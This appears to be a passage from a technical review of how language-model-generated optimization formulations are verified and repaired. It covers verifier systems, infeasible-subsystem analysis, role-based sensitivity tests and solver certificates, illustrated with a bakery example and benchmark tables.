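| Opt-Verifier, structure | Descriptions drawn from the text and the formulation | Yes, if the first description includes the tins |
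| Opt-Verifier, solution | The best plan and the text | No, since 6 cakes and 4 pies is a valid plan |
| TriVAL | Each stage and what it came from | Yes, if the validator notices |
| VeriSimpl | Sample plans and the text | Only by chance, since there is no tin constraint to vary |

All of them rely on a language model to interpret the problem text. Suppose the bakery's text says "the oven has room for 10 items". This could mean 10 items a day or 10 at a time, with several batches a day. If the baker means 10 a day but the generator assumes several batches, the generator will leave out the daily limit. A checker that makes the same assumption will approve the formulation.

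Abdul Rahman and colleagues found such cases among the wrong answers that passed all of VeriSimpl's checks. In a shift-scheduling problem, the program and the checker misinterpreted "start time" in the same way. In another problem, both left out some of the costs. Abdul Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their questions assume the program's variables are correct and don't cover requirements that the program leaves out completely.

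Opt-Verifier is especially prone to this problem because it uses the same description to write the formulation and to check it. If the description leaves out the tins, the formulation probably will too, and the two will match. TriVAL at least lists the ambiguities it finds, but it has a language model resolve them without asking the user.

Using one language model to write the optimization model and another to check it should help somewhat. In the OptArgus test, DeepSeek-V3.2 audited outputs from 12 other language models as well as its own. But two language models can still misread an ambiguous sentence the same way, and only the person with the problem knows which reading is right.

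### Finding constraints that conflict

The solver can sometimes narrow down the error. If no plan satisfies all the constraints, the model is infeasible, and many solvers can find an *irreducible infeasible subsystem* (IIS), a set of constraints that can't all hold together but stops conflicting if any one of them is removed.

Suppose the bakery's code says *p* ≤ 1 instead of *p* ≤ 8, although the bakery must make at least 2 pies. One simple method tries leaving out each constraint in turn:

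1. Without the oven limit, the model is still infeasible, so the solver discards that limit.
2. Without the mould limit, it is still infeasible, so the solver discards that too.
3. Without *p* ≤ 1, a plan exists, so the solver puts this constraint back.
4. Without *p* ≥ 2, a plan exists, so the solver puts this one back as well.

The IIS is *p* ≤ 1 and *p* ≥ 2. In a model with thousands of constraints, finding the IIS can greatly reduce the search for an error. But the solver can't determine which constraint is wrong. Deleting *p* ≥ 2 would make the model feasible and give a plan of 6 cakes and 1 pie, worth 34 dollars. The right repair is to change the 1 in *p* ≤ 1 to an 8, but finding it requires the problem text.

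A repair that only restores feasibility may therefore leave the model wrong. An IIS also can't reveal a missing constraint, because leaving out a constraint allows more plans and so never makes a model infeasible.

Fang and colleagues describe a model whose infeasibility gave little indication of the cause. The formulation applied a storage limit to stock at the end of the month instead of after each purchase. The code matched the formulation, so rereading the code would not have revealed the error. TriVAL's formulation validator found the error and corrected the constraint, which made the model feasible.

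### Repairs that break correct models

The clearest evidence that checking leads to successful repair comes from Fang and colleagues, who added TriVAL's formulation and code validators to OR-LLM-Agent, another modeling system, and kept its original stages. Average accuracy rose by 5.4 points on IndustryOR, to 83.2%, and by 18.2 points on NL4COP, to 70.2%.

These are net gains. The NL4COP increase of about 27 problems out of 150 could mean that repair fixed 27 models and broke none, or that it fixed 35 and broke 8. The difference matters to someone whose original model was right. Counting fixed and broken models separately would also show whether a system should repair every model it flags or ask a person first.

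The estimate for OptArgus shows how false alarms could cancel out the benefit. Among 1,000 outputs, it would give 87 correct warnings and 125 false ones. If a repair system fixed half of the faulty models it received and broke a third of the correct ones, it would fix about 43 and break about 42.

### Does better diagnosis lead to better repair?

Li and colleagues didn't test whether OptArgus's findings help anyone repair a model. Liu and colleagues tested repair by applying Opt-Verifier to formulations from several other systems. The table gives accuracy on ComplexLP. Of the three test sets with results for all four systems, it had the widest spread in starting accuracy.

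| Starting system | Alone (%) | With Opt-Verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ORLM | 38.8 | 59.6 |
| OptiMUS | 45.0 | 61.0 |
| AlphaOpt | 62.6 | 68.7 |
| OptiMind | 64.0 | 69.7 |

Opt-Verifier improved every system, but the weaker ones gained much more. Accuracies spanned 25 points before repair and only 10 after. Opt-Verifier's own formulations reached 66.7%, near the middle of the repaired results. One explanation is that the language model making the repairs often rewrites the formulation using its own knowledge, so the quality of the original matters less. The diagnosis may still guide the rewriting, but these results don't separate its effect from that of the model's own knowledge.

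TriVAL's results have a similar limitation. Its validators use about 50% more tokens on NL4COP, and each can trigger several revisions. Fang and colleagues didn't compare these revisions with unguided new attempts using the same number of tokens. To measure the value of diagnosis, researchers could give the same repair model a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none, with the same number of attempts each time.

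## What can a solver prove about an optimization model without a reference answer?

Without a reference answer, a solver can prove that some optimization models are wrong, but it can't prove that one is right. One can change a number in the problem, solve the model again, and check whether the optimal value changed in a way that is possible for a correct model. If a bakery gets a bigger oven, for example, its best possible profit can't fall, so a model in which it falls is wrong. Such a proof depends on knowing what each number means, which a language model usually has to work out from the problem text.

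### Checking whether the value moves

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for constraints that seem to have no effect. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001, or a demand by 100, and solves the model again. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, it treats the constraint as missing and asks the language model for a repair. It logs a change between 5% and 30% without requesting a repair. The constraint passes if the change is larger or the problem becomes infeasible.

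This rule catches the bakery's missing tin limit. Cutting the number of pie tins from 8 to 0.008 leaves the correct model with no feasible plan, because the bakery must make at least 2 pies. The model without a tin limit still returns 46 dollars, so ReLoop flags it.

The rule fails when a correct model has a lot of spare capacity. Suppose the bakery also has a cold store with room for 20,000 items. ReLoop cuts this to 20, which is still twice what the oven can hold, so the value stays at 46 and ReLoop wrongly reports a missing constraint. Cutting the capacity to zero would fix this case but not others. Li and Hai describe a problem with three depots in which the cheapest plan leaves one closed. Even cutting the closed depot's capacity to zero changes nothing, so the threshold rule flagged a correct model. They prove that a threshold of zero never flags anything and that any higher threshold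 will flag some correct models.

False alarms trigger repairs that can break a correct model, so ReLoop undoes any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%. On ComplexLP, adding these tests to Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 11 answers and made 2 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%. But the 4% rule would also undo a correct repair of the bakery's missing oven limit, since that repair lowers the optimal value from 62 to 46.

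The tests did not change Claude's strict accuracy of 31.1% on RetailOpt-190, a set of retail problems with many interacting constraints. Most of the errors were consistent but wrong formulations of the problem, whose results still change plausibly when a number changes.

### Giving every number a role

Li and Hai use the direction and limits of the response instead of a threshold. They first give each number in the problem a role. It can be a capacity, a requirement, a cost, a reward, a share of a total, or a rate, such as the oven space that one cake takes up. The bakery's oven, moulds and tins are capacities, its two-pie minimum is a requirement, and its profits are rewards. The roles determine which responses are possible:

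| Test | Change | What a correct model must do | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise one number | Do no worse with more capacity, and no better with a higher requirement | An 11th oven place raises profit from 46 to 50 |
| Curvature | Try three evenly spaced capacities | Gain no more from the second increase than from the first | Going from 7 to 8 oven places adds 5 dollars, and from 8 to 9 adds 4 |
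| Crush | Set a capacity to zero or a requirement very high | Have no feasible plan, if the other constraints guarantee this | Zero tins conflict with the two-pie minimum |
| Pricing out | Make a product extremely expensive or wasteful | Give the same value as banning the product | If one cake fills a million oven places, profit is 32, as it is without cakes |
| Zero requirements | Remove every requirement from a cost problem | Cost exactly nothing | A bakery with no orders to fill spends nothing |
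| Swap | Exchange all the numbers of two interchangeable products | Give the same value | Without the two-pie minimum, swapping the numbers for cakes and pies still gives 46 |

The direction test catches reversed inequalities. If the bakery's formulation has *p* ≤ 2 instead of *p* ≥ 2, its optimal value is 38. Raising the requirement from 2 pies to 3 increases that value to 42, which reveals the error because a stricter requirement can never increase profit. *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) uses a related test for optimization models whose plans need other parties' agreement, checking that proposed quantities move in the right direction when prices change.

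The curvature test uses the rule of diminishing returns. If *v*(*b*) is the best profit with capacity *b*, then

$$v(b)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(v(b-\delta)+v(b+\delta)\big)$$

With 7, 8 and 9 oven places, the bakery earns 33, 38 and 42 dollars, and 38 is above 37.5, the average of 33 and 42. If the model minimizes a cost, the middle value should be at or below the average instead. The solver has to allow fractional plans in this test, because problems with whole-number variables don't always follow the rule.

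Only the swap test can reliably catch a single number in the wrong units. Suppose the formulation multiplies the profit on cakes by 10, so that each cake earns 50 dollars. It passes every test that changes one number at a time, because it behaves exactly like a correct model of a bakery whose cakes do earn 50 dollars. Without the two-pie minimum, its value is 316. After the swap, cakes earn 4 × 10 = 40 dollars and the bakery can make 8 of them, so the value becomes 330. The swap should leave the value unchanged, so the formulation fails the test.

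### What a failed test proves

Li and Hai prove that their tests are sound, which means that, assuming exact arithmetic, a correct formulation passes every test whose conditions hold. A failed test therefore proves that the formulation doesn't fit the roles, but a formulation that passes every test may still have an error that the tests can't detect.

For most of the tests, "correct" means that each number appears only where its role allows. A capacity, for example, must stand alone on the right-hand side of one "at most" constraint. This rule suits short textbook problems but excludes some valid formulations, such as the earlier warehouse example, where the capacity multiplies a yes-or-no variable.

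The implemented tests also need some practical assumptions. For example, the program makes a product too expensive to choose by using very large numbers instead of infinity, which can fail when costs are extremely uneven.

### Setting the pie tins to zero

The crush test proves that the bakery model without a tin limit is faulty. When no tins are available, the correct model has no feasible plan because *p* ≤ 0 conflicts with *p* ≥ 2. The faulty model still returns 46.

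The crush test depends on the problem's other constraints. The table applies it to each constraint that a language model might leave out.

| Missing constraint | Value with the original data | Change | Correct model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven room | 62 | No oven room | No feasible plan | 62 |
| Cake moulds | 48 | No moulds | 32 | 48 |
| Pie tins | 46 | No tins | No feasible plan | 46 |
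| At least 2 pies | 46 | At least 1,000 pies | No feasible plan | 46 |

The test catches three of the four omissions, including the two that value match misses. It can't be used for the moulds, because a bakery without moulds can still make pies.

The crush test doesn't need a reference value, but it does need a *declared structure*, a trusted statement of the problem's constraints. The solver uses this before the test to confirm that a correct model would have no feasible plan. In the experiments, the declared structure came from the official annotations of NL4OPT, a set of short word problems, so it was in effect a reference formulation. Someone who has a reference formulation could also catch the missing mould limit by comparing the values 32 and 48 directly.

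### How many errors the tests find

Li and Hai ran their tests on 326 correct formulations from NL4OPT and flagged none. Their own version of ReLoop's threshold rule flagged 54.9%. They then made 6,947 faulty or altered versions, each with one change.

| Change to the formulation | Caught with the declared structure (%) | Caught without it (%) | Caught by the threshold rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
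| Inequality reversed | 73.3 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| Constraint missing | 42.9 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4 | 16.5 | 62.9 |
| Objective term missing | 44.2 | 19.9 | 89.8 |
| Maximise and minimise confused | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.4 |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 78.4 |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |

The first five rows show the core errors. With the declared structure, the tests caught 56.1% of them. The threshold rule caught a larger share of most error types, but it also flagged more than half of the correct formulations, so its warnings are much less informative.

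The tests caught 40.4% of the 1,321 errors that left the optimal value unchanged and are detectable according to the theory. This is the method's best result, because value match would miss all of these errors. But the result again relies on the declared structure.

The tests are also cheap. Checking a formulation took about 25 solver calls and 0.014 seconds on average, although these were small problems.

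### What stays invisible

Some changes that the tests miss are harmless. Doubling the whole objective, for example, doesn't change the best plan. A redundant constraint is also harmless if it never affects the best plan for any data the company will use. The tests can't confirm that it never will, because they only show how the model behaves on the data tested.

Missing constraints are a much more serious gap. Without a declared structure, the only guide to what a correct model should do is the formulation under test. If that formulation has no tin limit, nothing in it implies that zero tins should be impossible. Li and Hai therefore skip the crush tests in deployment, and detection of missing constraints falls to zero. The rates in the table imply that detection across the five core errors together falls from 56.1% to about 29%.

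A simpler check could fill part of the gap. Li and Hai have the language model refer to each number by a label in its formulation, and their program rejects a formulation that leaves out a listed number. This should catch a missing tin limit, because the formulation would never use the 8. The zero in the table evidently doesn't include this check.

It wouldn't catch a missing constraint that has no number of its own, such as the rule that a closed depot can't ship anything. In the depot problem, removing that rule for one depot lowered the cost from $2,760 to $2,150, and no test failed.

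### When a language model assigns the roles

In deployment, a language model has to read the problem and decide each number's role. These roles may be wrong, just as a theorem statement in Lean may be, so a failed test proves only that the roles and the formulation are inconsistent.

Li and Hai measured how often this happens. They had Qwen2.5-7B assign the roles and write eight formulations for each NL4OPT problem. Of the 562 formulations with the right value, the tests flagged 155. A language model and then people examined these flags:

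| Finding | Formulations | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The failed test identified a real error | 5 | 3.2 |
| The roles were wrong, but the formulation had another error | 31 | 20.0 |
| The roles were wrong and the formulation was sound | 119 | 76.8 |

Only 36 of the 155 flagged formulations (23.2%) had a structural defect, and in 31 of those 36 the test had failed for the wrong reason. One common mistake was the language model labeling a rate as a capacity. If it labels the 3 in "3 eggs per cake" as a capacity, the formulation passes the direction test only if profit rises or stays the same as that number grows. A correct formulation can fail this test, because profit may fall when each cake needs more eggs.

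To reduce such false alarms, Li and Hai added a rule that skips a test when the formulation uses the number somewhere its role doesn't allow. This cut the flags on formulations with the right value from 155 to 13. The share of flagged formulations with a wrong value rose from 62.7% to 92.0%, but the tests caught only 15.9% of the wrong-value formulations, down from 27.6%. The rule must also have removed the flags from at least 23 of the 36 structurally defective formulations, since at most 13 of them can still be flagged.

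The tests do little to help choose among the eight formulations. On NL4OPT, a majority vote chose a formulation with the right value for 39.3% of problems. Removing flagged formulations before the vote changed this to 36.4%, or to 41.0% with the extra rule, and neither difference was statistically significant. On EasyLP, filtering with the threshold rule lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 29.8% because it removed so many correct formulations.

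### Testing particular plans

Another way to find a missing constraint is to give the model a plan that breaks only that constraint. A plan of 1 cake and 9 pies breaks only the tin limit, so the correct model rejects it and the faulty one accepts it. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for vehicle routing. It also tests a feasible plan, to catch constraints that shouldn't be there.

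The method catches omissions that leave the optimal value unchanged, but its test plans come from reference code that experts wrote for each type of routing problem, so the method is most useful for training. An 8-billion-parameter language model, trained using these tests for both its examples and its rewards, solved 93% of the problems in the researchers' routing benchmark on its first attempt.

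When no reference code exists, a language model can judge the plans instead, as in Abdul Rahman and colleagues' system, but its judgments aren't proofs.

### Proving that the code matches the formulation

A solver can fully prove a narrower claim, that a language model's written formulation matches its own code. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's equivalence test needs a trusted second formulation, but this comparison does not. The system in *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) either proves that the formulation and the code allow the same plans and rank them in the same order, or finds a plan or pair of plans on which they differ.

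In a test on 18,204 outputs from six Qwen2.5 models, the system proved that the formulation and code matched in 7,867 cases and differed in 1,905. Most of the rest lacked a readable formulation or working code.

With repairs, matches rose from 43.2% to 88.2%, but right answers rose only from 27.1% to 40.2%. Most of the new matches came from generating missing code from the formulation, or a missing formulation from the code, so the two agreed by construction. If both leave out the tin limit, they still match. The system can also check requirements taken from the problem text, but only after they have been translated correctly into formulas.

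In the same experiments, ReLoop flagged only 0.4% of the matching pairs. This seems to conflict with the 54.9% that Li and Hai found for correct formulations. But the results table calls the method "ReLoop execution", so the comparison may not have included the threshold test.

### A certificate and a PRM score

A failed test produces a certificate, which records the number that was changed and the values before and after. For the reversed pie constraint, the certificate would show that raising the minimum from 2 pies to 3 increased profit from 38 to 42 dollars. Anyone can confirm this by rerunning the solver. A process reward model (PRM) might instead give the constraint a score of 0.05, an estimate learned from labelled examples. A user can't confirm that score without checking the constraint some other way.

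A PRM takes the problem text as input, so it can detect that the text mentions pie tins and the formulation doesn't. The solver tests can't do this in deployment. A high PRM score is also some evidence that a step is right, whereas a formulation with a missing constraint can pass every solver test.

Li and Hai compared their solver tests with DeepSeek-V4-flash acting as a judge, rather than with a PRM. On 132 altered formulations and 60 correct ones, a vote over five of the model's judgements caught 93.2% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct formulations. The solver tests, with the official annotations available, caught 47.7% of the alterations and flagged none of the correct formulations.

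There were 108 alterations after excluding the two kinds that the solver tests can't detect. Both methods caught 62 of these, the judge alone caught 43 and the solver tests alone caught one. The certificates therefore added almost nothing to the number of errors found. They helped show which of the judge's warnings needed no further checking, but that works only when the roles are right.
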